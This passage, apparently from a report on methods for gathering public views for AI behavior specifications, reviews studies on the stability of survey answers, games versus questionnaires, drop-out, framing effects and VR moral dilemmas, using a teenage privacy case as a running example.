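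In a smaller check reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI replies twice, three days apart. Their judgments that one reply was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one reply was judged "much better". Excluding close comparisons is reasonable when testing a model, but a behavior specification has to cover them too.

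### Longer gaps and real money

Economists have run repeated surveys over much longer periods, mainly to find out whether old estimates of what people would pay for a cleaner environment are still usable. In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) asked 1,000 people in German-speaking Switzerland to choose either no change or one of two plans that would reduce chemical traces in rivers and lakes but raise their water bill. They gave the same people the same six choices 6 and 24 months later. Among the 131 who answered all three surveys, 63% of choices were the same after six months and 59% after two years. If people had answered at random but picked each option as often overall, about 40% of choices would have matched.

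When the researchers repeated a question within a single sitting, people picked the same option only 80% of the time. So roughly half of the inconsistency seen after six months was already present within minutes, before anyone had much chance to reconsider.

The results for the whole group were more stable than individual answers. The share of people choosing each option hardly changed, and the weights they gave to cost, risk and the other features were statistically indistinguishable after two years. The amounts they would pay were less stable. The average calculated from the choices of those 131 people fell from 103 francs a year to 77 after six months, then rose to 87. The average also fell over two years when the researchers asked directly for a maximum amount. That drop was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of stability because only 69 people could be compared.

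The order of the questions had a larger effect than the passing of two years. In the last survey, people who named a maximum amount before making the choices averaged 157 francs, and those who named it afterwards averaged 95 francs. A developer that repeated its survey with the questions in the same order each time would not detect such an effect, however stable the answers seemed.

Some studies find good stability. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen choose between bags of apples twelve times. Participants then had to buy the bag they had chosen in one randomly drawn round, using money the researchers supplied. When they repeated the choices two weeks later, they made the same choice 79% of the time. After correction for chance, the agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about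 the same as the 0.64 and 0.65 in two earlier studies of health care choices. But most people know what kind of apple they like and can taste the result, so this study probably overstates how stable their answers about an AI model's behavior would be. After the second survey, 68% of participants could not say whether they had changed any of their answers. Researchers who want to know whether a game changed people's minds should therefore compare their answers from before and after the game rather than rely on asking them.

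### Noise or a change of mind

Changing an answer is not a defect if the person has found a good reason to do so. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people change their answers. They gave 288 people, nearly all from the UK, six dilemmas in which someone could cause one person's death to save five others, and repeated them about a week later. On average, 14% of answers crossed from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, ranging from 8 to 20% by dilemma. The average crossing covered more than half of the scale. Still, 46% of participants did not cross the middle on any dilemma.

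The researchers then brought 241 of these people back for a third round. Those who had switched on a dilemma were more likely than others to switch on it again, whereas people who change their minds for a reason should mostly keep the new view. Scores on three tests of thinking style predicted changes weakly or not at all, although open-minded and reflective people should have changed more often if reasoning drove the changes. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about a fifth of the switches.

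These results are not conclusive. People may have switched repeatedly because they were torn on some dilemmas, even if many of their other changes were lasting. The researchers also acknowledge that people are often wrong about why they changed an answer. But given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to treat an unexplained change as moral progress.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas of this kind with items from two moral questionnaires and found similar stability. A developer may therefore get no steadier answers by asking people about care and agency in general than by asking about the girl.

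Keswani and colleagues examined how each person's fitted model changed between sessions. Participants with steady answers came to rely more on whichever detail mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better. Their choices would look the same either way. In the least stable group, the weights kept shifting from session to session, possibly because people were careless or because they treated each pair of patients as a new problem.

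Some people who switch answers have not changed their minds. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without contradicting herself. Researchers cannot distinguish her from someone who is confused if the survey forces a choice, but adding a "no preference" option would help. If many people chose that option in the girl's case, the developer would have more freedom in setting the default.

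Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why a person changed their answers, and they recommend collecting reasons as well. But reasons need checking too, because they may not match the choices. When participants who had completed all five sessions scored how important each detail was, those with the steadiest choices tended to rate more details as important than their choices reflected. The groups did not differ in this way when they ranked the details instead.

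Games might do better than this, but the improvement would be hard to detect. Suppose a game cut the share of answers that differ from a person's settled view from 15% to 10%. People would then give the same answer in two sessions 82% of the time, up from 74.5%, and a true split of 60 to 40 would appear as 58 to 42. If each person answered one divisive question twice, researchers would need about 470 people in the game and another 470 in the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain in agreement. They would need fewer people if they asked several such questions.

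## Randomized comparisons of games with questionnaires

Teams in Britain, Switzerland and the Netherlands have given some people a game and others a questionnaire on the same subject. None has reported asking both groups again weeks later, so their studies can't show whether people who play a game give steadier answers.

### The games and their rivals

*Testing Design Bioethics Methods* (Lyreskog, Pavarini and colleagues, 2022) studied a problem similar to that of the girl who skips meals. Its game, *Tracing Tomorrow*, is about digital phenotyping, which means using data from people's phones and online activity to predict their mental health. Players aged 16 to 18 decide, among other things, whether to tell their parents about a risk assessment. A survey platform randomly assigned British teenagers to the game, which took 15 to 20 minutes, or to a questionnaire with equivalent questions in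 the same order. The questionnaire had no continuous story and gave less detail, so the two groups' materials differed in content as well as format.

Several Swiss experiments concern wastewater, a topic on which few people have firm views. Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid (2023), in *Gamified online surveys*, asked German-speaking Swiss adults to weigh ten conflicting objectives and choose among six ways of treating a rural town's sewage. In the gamified version, the respondent runs for mayor of New Waterton after a wastewater scandal in the next town. An engineer explains the options, ten citizens each argue for one objective, and the respondent defends her priorities in the local bar before a journalist publishes them. The researchers describe only one ending, in which she wins the election. Her priorities don't seem to affect the outcome, so this is a gamified survey rather than a serious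 game.

The researchers also tested a consistency check that they call a learning loop. Half of the respondents in each format gave their weights by two different methods, saw both sets of results side by side and could revise them. This 2 × 2 design, with 785 people in the final analysis, separates the effect of the story from the effect of the checking. *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?* (Aubert, Schmid and Lienert, 2023) reports a companion experiment that used the same four combinations to measure what 769 respondents learned.

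The two formats were much more alike in a Dutch study of pensions. Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats*, asked members of the construction industry's pension fund how much risk they would accept for a higher pension. In one version, members captained a boat and steered toward the "island" they preferred, accompanied by seagulls and the sound of water. In the other, they chose a "pension". The amounts, the probabilities and the rest of the wording were identical. The researchers call the boat version a serious game, but steering the boat only selects an answer, as ticking a box would.

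In *Ensured Energy*, Simpson, Jones and colleagues (2025) added a game to a Swiss opinion survey. Players' choices did have consequences in this game. The player runs the national energy system for ten turns, up to 2050, and has to supply enough energy every summer and winter on a limited budget. New plants take up land, policies can fail to win public support and cold spells push up demand. The researchers invited 6,000 people from the population register and randomly assigned the 2,025 who took part either to play between the two parts of the survey or to go straight on to the second part. This design can show whether a game changes people's survey answers, but not whether playing itself caused the change, because the other group received no briefing in place of the game.

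### Who dropped out

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but they stay alike only if similar people drop out of each. In all of these studies, fewer people stayed in the game group than in the questionnaire group.

| Study | Share counted | Questionnaire | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyreskog and colleagues | Kept for analysis, assuming equal numbers started | 71% | 37% |
| Aubert and colleagues, on experience | Kept for analysis, without learning loops | 47% | 33% |
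| | Kept for analysis, with learning loops | 36% | 21% |
| Aubert and colleagues, on learning | Kept for analysis, without learning loops | 56% | 45% |
| | Kept for analysis, with learning loops | 44% | 20% |
| Goossens and colleagues | Completed, out of everyone invited | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Simpson and colleagues | Completed the second part of the survey | 100% | 74% |

The imbalance is most damaging for *Tracing Tomorrow*. The researchers analyzed 301 of the 554 teenagers who began the study. Of these, 198 had answered the questionnaire and only 103 had played the game. Players had to open the game in a new browser tab and then return to the survey. Many did not, and the system excluded them. Those who did may have been more patient or more interested in the topic than the others, and such people might have rated any format highly.

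Suppose equal numbers started in each group and, in the worst case, the 103 remaining players were those who would have rated the questionnaire highest. They would correspond to the top 52% of the questionnaire group (103 ÷ 198). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average of that top 52% is about 0.77 standard deviations above the average of the whole group. The exclusions alone could therefore create a gap that large, even if the game had no effect.

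Even with selection this extreme, a difference would remain in how strongly players felt they were inside the world of the task, which Lyreskog and colleagues put at 0.94 standard deviations. The differences in enjoyment (0.66) and self-reported insight (0.40) would not remain. Such extreme selection is unlikely, and the game probably was more enjoyable, but nobody can say by how much.

The wastewater experiments had different problems. A server crashed during data collection for the gamified versions. Some respondents thought the request to choose an avatar and a name was a registration form, and told the researchers that it seemed "unsafe and not serious". The plain versions ran in March and April 2021 and the gamified ones in October and November, so anything that changed in between could have affected the comparison. The test of learning loops is sounder, because versions with and without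 them ran in the same months.

Goossens and colleagues sent Dutch pension members either a questionnaire or a game, with an invitation that did not reveal the format. Of those sent the questionnaire, 9.3% answered the first question, compared with 6.3% of those sent the game. After that question, the questionnaire kept 89% of its respondents and the game kept 87%. Most of the gap between the formats therefore arose before the first answer, perhaps when people saw the opening screen. The researchers had built the game partly to attract blue-collar workers, whom they used as a stand-in for people with weaker reading skills, but these workers were no more likely to finish the game than the questionnaire.

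In the energy study, only 28% of the people assigned to play completed at least seven of the ten rounds. Those who did had a median age of 40, compared with 51 for the rest, and were somewhat more worried about the climate. The game ran only on desktop computers, so people who tried to open it on a phone couldn't play. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the game probably failed to reach those who would have benefited most. An AI developer that invited its users to play a game about the girl might likewise hear mostly from people who already follow debates about AI.

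### Enjoyment and involvement

Teenagers who played *Tracing Tomorrow* reported more immersion and enjoyment than those who answered a questionnaire, and one 16-year-old compared the game to scrolling through Instagram. The published effect sizes for immersion and losing track of time are both 0.20, but the test statistics printed beside them correspond to about 0.41 and 0.34. The two groups did not differ significantly in curiosity or desire to learn more. All participants rated their experience against surveys they had taken before, which probably favored the game because it was new to them.

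The story and the learning loops impressed Swiss adults much less, together explaining only 1 to 5% of the variation in their ratings, depending on the aspect of the experience. The story made the survey seem slightly more playful and sociable, and the loops made it seem harder, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. People's feelings of freedom, competence and connection to others explained 15 to 31% of the variation. Aubert and colleagues concluded that gamification "currently cannot be recommended for surveys targeting a general population", given the drop-out, the small benefits and the cost of development.

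The two results need not conflict. The British participants were teenagers who spent a quarter of an hour on a question about their own generation, while the Swiss participants spent most of an hour on the topic of sewage. A game about an AI assistant would be more like the British case if teenagers played it, but a developer also needs the views of people who find games tiresome.

Involvement would be a drawback if players answered in character. To check for this, Lyreskog and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "The choices I made in the survey represent my own values". Players and questionnaire respondents rated their answers as equally authentic, which the researchers took as a sign that few players were role-playing. They had asked players to play as themselves and had given them no avatar.

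This evidence is reassuring but weak. With groups of this size and the researchers' strict threshold, a difference smaller than about 0.31 standard deviations would not have counted as significant. People are also poor judges of their own consistency. In the Copenhagen apple study, most participants couldn't say whether they had changed an answer. A comparison of the choices the teenagers made in each group would be more informative, but the researchers did not report one.

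### Learning

In the companion experiment, Aubert and colleagues tested respondents' knowledge of wastewater before and after the survey. Scores on the ten objectives rose by 1.5 points out of 10 on average, and scores on the six options by 0.6 out of 6. Respondents with the gamified version gained about half a point more on the objectives than those with the plain one, and learning loops added about 0.4 points. Neither feature clearly improved learning about the options. The versions explained only 1.7% of the variation in learning about the objectives, far less than differences between individuals did.

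Some of the gain could come from the extra time respondents spent. The median respondent took 42 minutes on the plain survey without loops and 65 minutes on the gamified survey with loops. Respondents might have learned just as much from a plain survey that held their attention for another twenty minutes.

Learning loops improved test scores, yet people who went through them felt they had learned less. This makes the insight that *Tracing Tomorrow* players reported harder to interpret, because the researchers asked whether the activity had helped them understand the issue but did not test their understanding. Nearly all players of the game's public release opened every optional fact button, which suggests they wanted information, but there is no comparable figure for people who answered the questionnaire.

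Even a small gain in knowledge could matter in the girl's case if it corrected a mistake that the answer depends on. The mother who thinks an alert includes a full transcript needs to learn only that it doesn't, and a half-point gain on a test might reflect that. But a developer could also state this fact in the first paragraph of a survey. The experiments do not show that a game would make the mother more likely to use the fact once she has learned it.

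### The answers themselves

The pension study offers the clearest comparison of answers. Goossens and colleagues estimated how strongly each person dislikes risk with a standard formula for the value of an amount of money *x*:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ (gamma) is zero, the person cares only about the average payout. The higher γ is, the more she would give up to avoid a gamble. The median γ was almost the same in the game and the questionnaire, but differed widely among the three ways the researchers posed the problem.

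The median γ was 5.6 when members made a series of choices between a safer and a riskier pension, 3.0 when they picked one pension from a list of four, and 0.3 when they divided money between an earlier and a later payment. For a pension with an even chance of paying €1,000 or €2,000 a month, someone with a γ of 5.6 would accept a guaranteed €1,150 or so instead, someone with 3.0 about €1,265, and someone with 0.3 about €1,475. Changing the form of the question could therefore move the answer by more than €300 a month, while the boat and the seagulls made almost no difference.

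The one exception was that, after the researchers accounted for age and type of work, older players were somewhat more risk-averse than older questionnaire respondents when dividing money over time, though not in the other two tasks. The game may also have held people's attention a little better, since players were about 6 percentage points less likely to choose the same letter in all five questions of the series, a possible sign of answering without thought. But they were no more certain of their answers. Nobody answered in both formats, so the near-identical medians don't show how any one person's answers would have differed.

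*The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample* (Goossens, Knoef and colleagues, 2022) examined the conflict among the three tasks more closely. People ranked in a similar order on the series of choices and the list of four, with a correlation of 0.46. Each of these tasks had almost no correlation (0.01) with the division of money over time. The researchers then simulated 10,000 people with known attitudes to risk. When they made half of these people answer each task at random, the simulated answers conflicted about as much as the real ones. The researchers suggest that many members were confused or did not know what they preferred.

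Another possible explanation is that both payments in the time task are certain, so a person who hates gambling but doesn't mind waiting could give answers that seem inconsistent but accurately reflect her preferences. Whichever explanation is right, members who played the game were no more consistent across tasks than the others. For a developer, this suggests that the type of task (choosing between two replies, setting a threshold or dividing up points) matters more than whether the screen looks like a game. However, pensions concern people's own money, and a more substantial game might have had more effect.

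The wastewater studies examined a different kind of answer, the weights people give to competing objectives. An analyst can use these to rank the options:

value of an option = sum of (weight of each objective × the option's score on it)

A fairly small error in the weights can reverse the recommendation. Suppose that alerting the girl's parents scores 1 for her safety and 0 for her trust, while urging her to tell an adult scores 0.4 for safety and 1 for trust. With weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for trust, alerting her parents scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.58. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, urging her to tell an adult scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.60.

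Sensible weights depend on how much the options differ. If every option kept the girl almost equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice, however much people care about it. If the gap in safety between the best and worst options shrank by half, a respondent who had weighted safety at 0.6 and trust at 0.4 should change the weights to about 0.43 and 0.57. People tend to keep their weights nearly the same, a bias called range insensitivity. Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022), in *Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis*, designed a game to make these gaps more noticeable and tested it in an experiment with 174 participants. The game was more entertaining than the control version. Participants learned about the objectives in both versions but didn't adjust their weights enough in either.

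Asking people to check their own consistency did not reliably help either. In the learning study, 40 of the 372 respondents with learning loops gave all objectives equal weight or put nearly all the weight on one, compared with 2 of the 397 without loops. The loops were not a significant cause in the study's statistical model, possibly because one of the four groups had no such cases, which makes that kind of model unreliable. Some respondents may have equalized their weights because they were tired, or because doing so is an easy way to make two sets of results agree. Equal weights are consistent, but they don't help a developer decide what to do when safety and trust conflict.

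Aubert and colleagues report that the election story led some players to forget that the survey was about their own preferences and to act as mediators for the townspeople instead. This did not show up in the rating scales, where respondents in both formats gave an average of about 4 on a five-point scale for having answered according to their own preferences. It did appear in the written comments, where about 7% of the players mentioned public acceptance or conflicting opinions, compared with 1.5% of the other respondents. The researchers welcomed the effect as a form of social learning.

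This is a fault in a study of personal preferences, but it could be an advantage for a behavior specification. A rule about the girl also applies to other people's daughters, so a participant who thinks as a mayor may give a more useful answer than one who thinks only of her own family. The developer still has to know whether each participant was answering for her own family or for everyone, and could probably find out with a single follow-up question after the game ("What would you want for your own family, and what rule should apply to everyone?").

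The comparisons provide no good evidence that a game makes answers more consistent, and the best-matched one suggests that decoration does very little. They are much less informative about games in which players experience the results of their choices. Of the games described here, only *Ensured Energy* clearly has this feature, and Simpson and colleagues left its effect on opinions to future work.

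### A trial that would measure stability

A trial for AI behavior could use about ten cases, most of them divisive, including the girl's. Participants would include teenagers, parents and adults without children. For each case, they would choose one of several possible assistant replies or "no preference", and explain why. Where a rule needs a threshold, they would set one, such as the number of weeks of skipped meals after which the assistant should stop keeping the secret.

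The researchers would randomly assign people to a questionnaire or a game. Both groups would get the same facts, including how often teenagers stop talking after an alert, using a figure from clinical research if one exists. The questionnaire would describe the consequences of each choice, while the game would make players deal with them, and both would take about the same time. Half the players would score more points for the girl's safety and half for her trust, so the researchers could see whether the scoring affected their opinions. Both formats would run in the same weeks, work on a phone and stay in one browser tab.

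Afterwards, everyone would answer the same plain questions about what a real assistant should do, with no story or points. The researchers would compare these answers rather than moves made in the game. They would repeat the questions after three weeks and again after three months, roughly the time between some revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec. The last round would also include some cases in a second wording to test for framing effects. With three rounds, they could distinguish people who changed their minds and kept the new view from people who wavered.

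A randomly chosen half of the participants would also answer the questions before the game or questionnaire, which would show how their opinions changed. Comparing the two halves would show whether remembering an early answer made later answers look more stable than they were.

Researchers would need to handle drop-out more carefully than they have so far. They should keep everyone in their assigned group and send the later questions even to people who quit the game halfway. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the measured effect smaller. The estimate of about 470 people in each group for a single divisive question assumes that everyone assigned to the game plays it. If a quarter don't play and answer like the questionnaire group, the number rises to about 870. If 30% of participants also fail to return for the later round, about 1,240 have to start in each group. If only 28% played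 properly, as in the energy study, each group would need about 6,500 people at the later round. Using several questions would reduce all of these figures, but making a short game that people finish would be cheaper still.

If the players' answers were steadier than the questionnaire group's, and players under both scoring systems reached similar views, a developer would have a good reason to pay for the game. If their answers were steadier but still favored what the scoring rewarded, the game would mainly have taught them its designer's priorities.

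## Experiments on format, story and assigned role

The boat and seagulls in the Dutch pension study hardly changed what members said about risk, but decoration is only part of what makes a game or speculative scene vivid. Designers also decide which options people can choose, how real a danger looks, what happens in the story and whose side each person takes. Experiments on self-driving cars, medicines, weapons and money suggest that some of these decisions can change people's answers substantially.

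### What people can choose

The Moral Machine is an online game about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. Users see two versions of a crash and pick the one that should happen. By 2018 they had made about 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories. The crashes vary by up to nine factors, such as the number, age, sex and social status of the victims, and the game's creators estimated how much each factor affected the choices. Users strongly favored saving more lives and younger people, and weakly favored saving women. Their choices don't affect the next crash, so the Moral Machine is closer to a gamified survey than to a serious game.

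Users had no way to say that a car should ignore a victim's sex or age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one trait at a time, and let a randomly chosen half also choose to treat both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

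The two figures are compatible. Hardly anyone wanted cars to take sex into account, but most people lean slightly one way, and a forced choice records even a slight preference. A developer that turned the first figure into a rule would be making cars act on a preference that almost nobody wants them to act on.

The third option had an advantage, however, because the first two mentioned killing and it did not. The Moral Machine's creators pointed this out in a reply to Bigman and Gray, adding that the same policy could be worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. 92.6% still chose this option when the people differed by sex. But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was at least 16 percentage points lower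 than with the first wording, and a small majority now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The second wording went to a different online panel, which may account for part of the drop.

The Moral Machine also produced unpublished results from a third method. After 13 crashes, users could set a slider for each of the nine features, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. The most common setting was equal treatment for sex, for fitness and for social status, although users had preferred to save people of high status in the game's crash scenarios. On the age slider, users still favored the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally.

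Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have anchored their answers. The users had also volunteered for the extra page. So the sliders don't settle the dispute about age, and the creators acknowledge that people may have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" on such questions. But a regulator could be fairly confident that the public wants cars to ignore sex and fitness, since people said so under both wordings and on the sliders.

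In the girl's case, if a survey offered only an alert or silence, one of them would get a majority even if most people would rather the assistant helped her choose an adult to tell. Adding that option would help, but its wording could still affect the answers, because "let her decide whom to tell" sounds much better than "leave her parents in the dark", even though both could describe the same reply. The fairest wording would state the main drawback of every option.

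### How real it looks

In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenes to 204 people, most of them university students. One group saw black-and-white line drawings and the other saw 3D animations, and both read a short description. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant ten considerations were to what a self-driving car should do. In a low-risk scene about damage to the car, the drawing group rated the car's condition 3.81 and physical harm to people 2.66. The animation group reversed the order, rating the car's condition 3.11 and physical harm 3.38.

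Gros and colleagues conclude that the animations gave people a deeper understanding and made them more concerned with minimizing harm. Their data suggest instead that the animations made harmless scenes look more dangerous. They asked participants whether each scene was critical, meaning that harm was likely. For scenes designed to be harmless, 60% of the drawing group correctly said no, compared with 50% of the animation group. Someone who thinks the car is about to hit a pedestrian will rate physical harm as more relevant even if her values haven't changed. One of the animation's two camera angles was from behind the pedestrian, which may have added to the impression of danger.

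The animations also raised ratings in general. Of the seven considerations that differed significantly between the groups, counting harmless and dangerous scenes separately, six scored higher with animation, including the victims' social status. In the dangerous scenes, both groups put physical harm first. The two groups took part about a year apart and were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result.

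In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Vass, Davison and colleagues (2019) asked 300 members of the public to choose between ways of prescribing drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. Before choosing, participants were randomly assigned to read a plain-text explanation or watch the same information as an animated story about Alex, a green stick figure with the disease. The two groups gave similar relative weight to waiting time, accuracy, infection risk and cost, but those who watched the animation chose more consistently.

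The researchers expressed the difference as a scale factor of 0.805, which multiplies the log-odds of a choice. Suppose someone who watched the story would pick her preferred plan over another 80% of the time. For a reader with the same preferences, the calculation is:

ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) × 0.805 = 1.39 × 0.805 ≈ 1.12

At log-odds of 1.12, the reader would pick that plan about 75% of the time, which is a useful gain for an introduction that took viewers less than a minute on average.

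The story may not explain all of the animation group's greater consistency. Of the 28 people who quit during the introduction, 23 were in that group. If they were impatient and would have answered carelessly, their leaving made the group look more consistent. The statistical model also assumed that everyone in a group had the same preferences, so disagreement between people could be mistaken for randomness. Vass and colleagues questioned people only once, so they measured consistency within one sitting, which may not last until the next week.

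In *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences*, Wright, Vass and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with newborn screening tests. Adults who watched an animation had much the same preferences as those who read the official leaflet, but their choices contained less random error.

In *Does being exposed to an educational tool influence patient preferences?*, Bywall, Veldwijk and colleagues (2021) found nearly the reverse among 675 Swedish patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Some patients read about treatments in plain text, while others got the same content in an interactive tool with pictures, icons for each risk and spoken commentary. Those who used the tool gave more weight to side effects, and those who read the text gave more weight to how well a drug worked and how it was taken. The tool did not make choices more consistent.

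This comparison was not fully randomized either, because some of the readers came from a commercial panel whose members saw only the text. The researchers found no sign that the source of recruits affected preferences. Before comparing the groups, they removed people who rushed or who nearly always chose the same side. This removed 64 of 422 readers but only 11 of 333 tool users, which could have hidden an improvement in consistency.

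The patients who used the tool may have understood the risks better, since they spent nine and a half minutes on the material and the readers spent two. Or the pictures may have made the side effects seem more important than they should. Bywall and colleagues suggest that the tool made the risks feel less hypothetical, which fits both explanations. Half of the patients had lived with the disease for more than ten years, so experience apparently doesn't stop people from being swayed by how information is presented. Parents of teenagers might be swayed just as easily about the girl.

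### Judging an act and doing it

Virtual reality lets people act. Most researchers have used two puzzles from philosophy. In the trolley dilemma, a person can pull a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the person can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

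In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 40 people either to read the footbridge dilemma or to face it in virtual reality with a headset and joystick. Of the 20 who read it, 20% called pushing the man acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Of the 20 in virtual reality, 70% pushed him.

The two groups differed in more than the headset. The people who wore it had just practiced pushing a virtual object when they heard a tone. During the scene, a voice told them that they could save the others by pushing the man, that they should do it now if they were going to, and that the choice was theirs. The people on the track shouted for help. The readers had none of this, and they read the dilemma alongside nine others.

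Later experiments found differences in the same direction, but they were often much smaller. The rates below come from *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers. They show the share of participants who accepted killing one person to save the others. The third row comes from *Simulating Moral Actions*, in which a robotic device imitated the feel of a push.

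| Experiment | On paper or screen | In virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, Francis and colleagues, first experiment | 20% | 70% |
| Footbridge, Francis and colleagues, second experiment | 10% | 63% |
| Footbridge, *Simulating Moral Actions*, first experiment | 41% | 54% |
| Footbridge, another team, 82 people | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge, another team, 107 people | 31% | 43% |
| Trolley, 40 people who did both versions | 76% | 95% |
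| Trolley, another team, 60 people | 77% | 82% |

In two driving experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, headsets made little difference. People preferred to spare the young and women whether they read about a crash, watched it on a screen or sat in a virtual car. They chose between victims but didn't have to push anyone by hand, and most decisions about an AI assistant don't involve physical force either. The footbridge results may therefore exaggerate the effect immersion would have in the girl's case.

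Researchers still disagree about the cause of the footbridge effect. One possible explanation is that people in a headset care more about the outcome because they see the five victims. In the experiment with 107 people, those in virtual reality mentioned the victims more when they explained their choice, while those who read the scenario talked more about the consequences for themselves. But when another team made the threat to the five more conspicuous, people did not push more often.

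In the trolley study where the same 40 people did both versions, those who read the dilemma first often acted differently in the headset. Those who started in the headset tended to give written answers that matched what they had done. Perhaps the experience convinced them, or perhaps they wanted to seem consistent, much as students in the noise experiments stuck to an arbitrary first price. If a developer asks players for their considered view straight after a vivid game, they could just repeat the choice they made in it.

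For a behavior specification, the judgment is usually the better guide, because a rule covers many conversations and can be written without time pressure or distress. Gros and colleagues similarly avoided headsets because they wanted people to judge the car's behavior as observers, not as the driver or a pedestrian. A headset could still show a parent how it feels to receive an alert at work, as long as researchers ask about the rule separately and later.

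### Killer robots and other stories

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of drawing on fears from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?*, which they summarized for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and the science fiction they had seen. Half got the film questions first, to remind them of the films, and the researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

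Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition only among the most devoted fans. The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, so the films may not have caused these views. Carpenter had earlier found that including "killer robots" in the campaign's name did not change support for banning the weapons. Labels may matter elsewhere, for instance when players choose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing whom it will favor.

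Claims about the situation seem to affect support for autonomous weapons more than frightening words do. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. Horowitz counts this as framing, but in a sense people are right to respond to it. If a weapon were the only way to protect soldiers, that would be a good reason to support it. The problem arises when a survey asserts this without evidence.

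A speculative scene combines frightening imagery with assumptions built into its plot. In the 2035 workshop, the plot might deserve more of the designer's attention than whether the kitchen panel looks too sinister. If the story gives the girl no friend, teacher or doctor to talk to, the assistant becomes the only one who can help. Participants will then judge its silence more harshly, and they may not notice that the designer chose to leave out other sources of help.

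The null results may not apply to workshops. Young and Carpenter only reminded people of films, most of which they had seen long before, whereas a workshop can have participants spend an afternoon working through a story. Other surveys have found that science fiction viewing predicts attitudes to AI, but this correlation doesn't show whether the films changed anyone's mind. A more direct test would randomly assign people to watch different stories about an AI assistant and question them again a month later.

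### Speaking for someone else

In 2014, researchers at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested whether people treat future generations better if someone present represents them. Groups of three students had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen to divide among themselves. If they took the larger sum, both amounts on offer to the next group fell by 900 yen. Five groups formed a chain. As RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) explains, purely self-interested people would always take the larger sum.

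Only 7 of 25 ordinary groups (28%) took the smaller sum. In another 35 groups, the researchers told one randomly chosen student to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although her pay still came from her own group's money. They call this student an imaginary future person, or an imaginary future generation. Of these 35 groups, 21 (60%) took the smaller sum.

The students' own opinions at the end of the discussion are more informative than the group decisions. About 70% of the representatives favored the smaller sum, but the researchers had practically told them to. Of the other students in their groups, 54% also favored it, compared with 28% of students in ordinary groups. These other students had no assigned role, so they seem to have responded to what the representative said or to her presence. The representative made the most difference in groups with few generous members.

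The 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions would be. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so one generous group may have influenced the next, and there were only 12 chains. The participants also left as soon as they had been paid, so the experiment can't show whether a student who had spoken for the future, or listened to someone who did, would have chosen differently a week later.

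*Future Design* (Saijo, 2019) reviews later laboratory and field work with the method, which has become a movement among Japanese researchers. Its supporters report that groups speaking for future residents make more innovative plans. That is useful to a town council, but participants may not still support those plans once they stop playing the role.

People can also hold two roles at once and answer differently in each. Three of the Moral Machine's creators had earlier surveyed nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, participants thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but would prefer to buy one that put the occupants first. Both answers may be sincere, since one is about a rule for everybody and the other is about a purchase.

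A workshop on the girl's case could borrow the Japanese design by asking one person in each group to speak for teenagers who will use the assistant. The developer should not count the arguments made in that role as the person's own opinion. It would learn more from what the other members think afterwards, and from what the person who played the role thinks a few weeks after giving it up. Real teenagers would be better representatives than adults imagining them, and the developer could invite some, which researchers who study future generations can't do.

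### Better understanding or a framing effect

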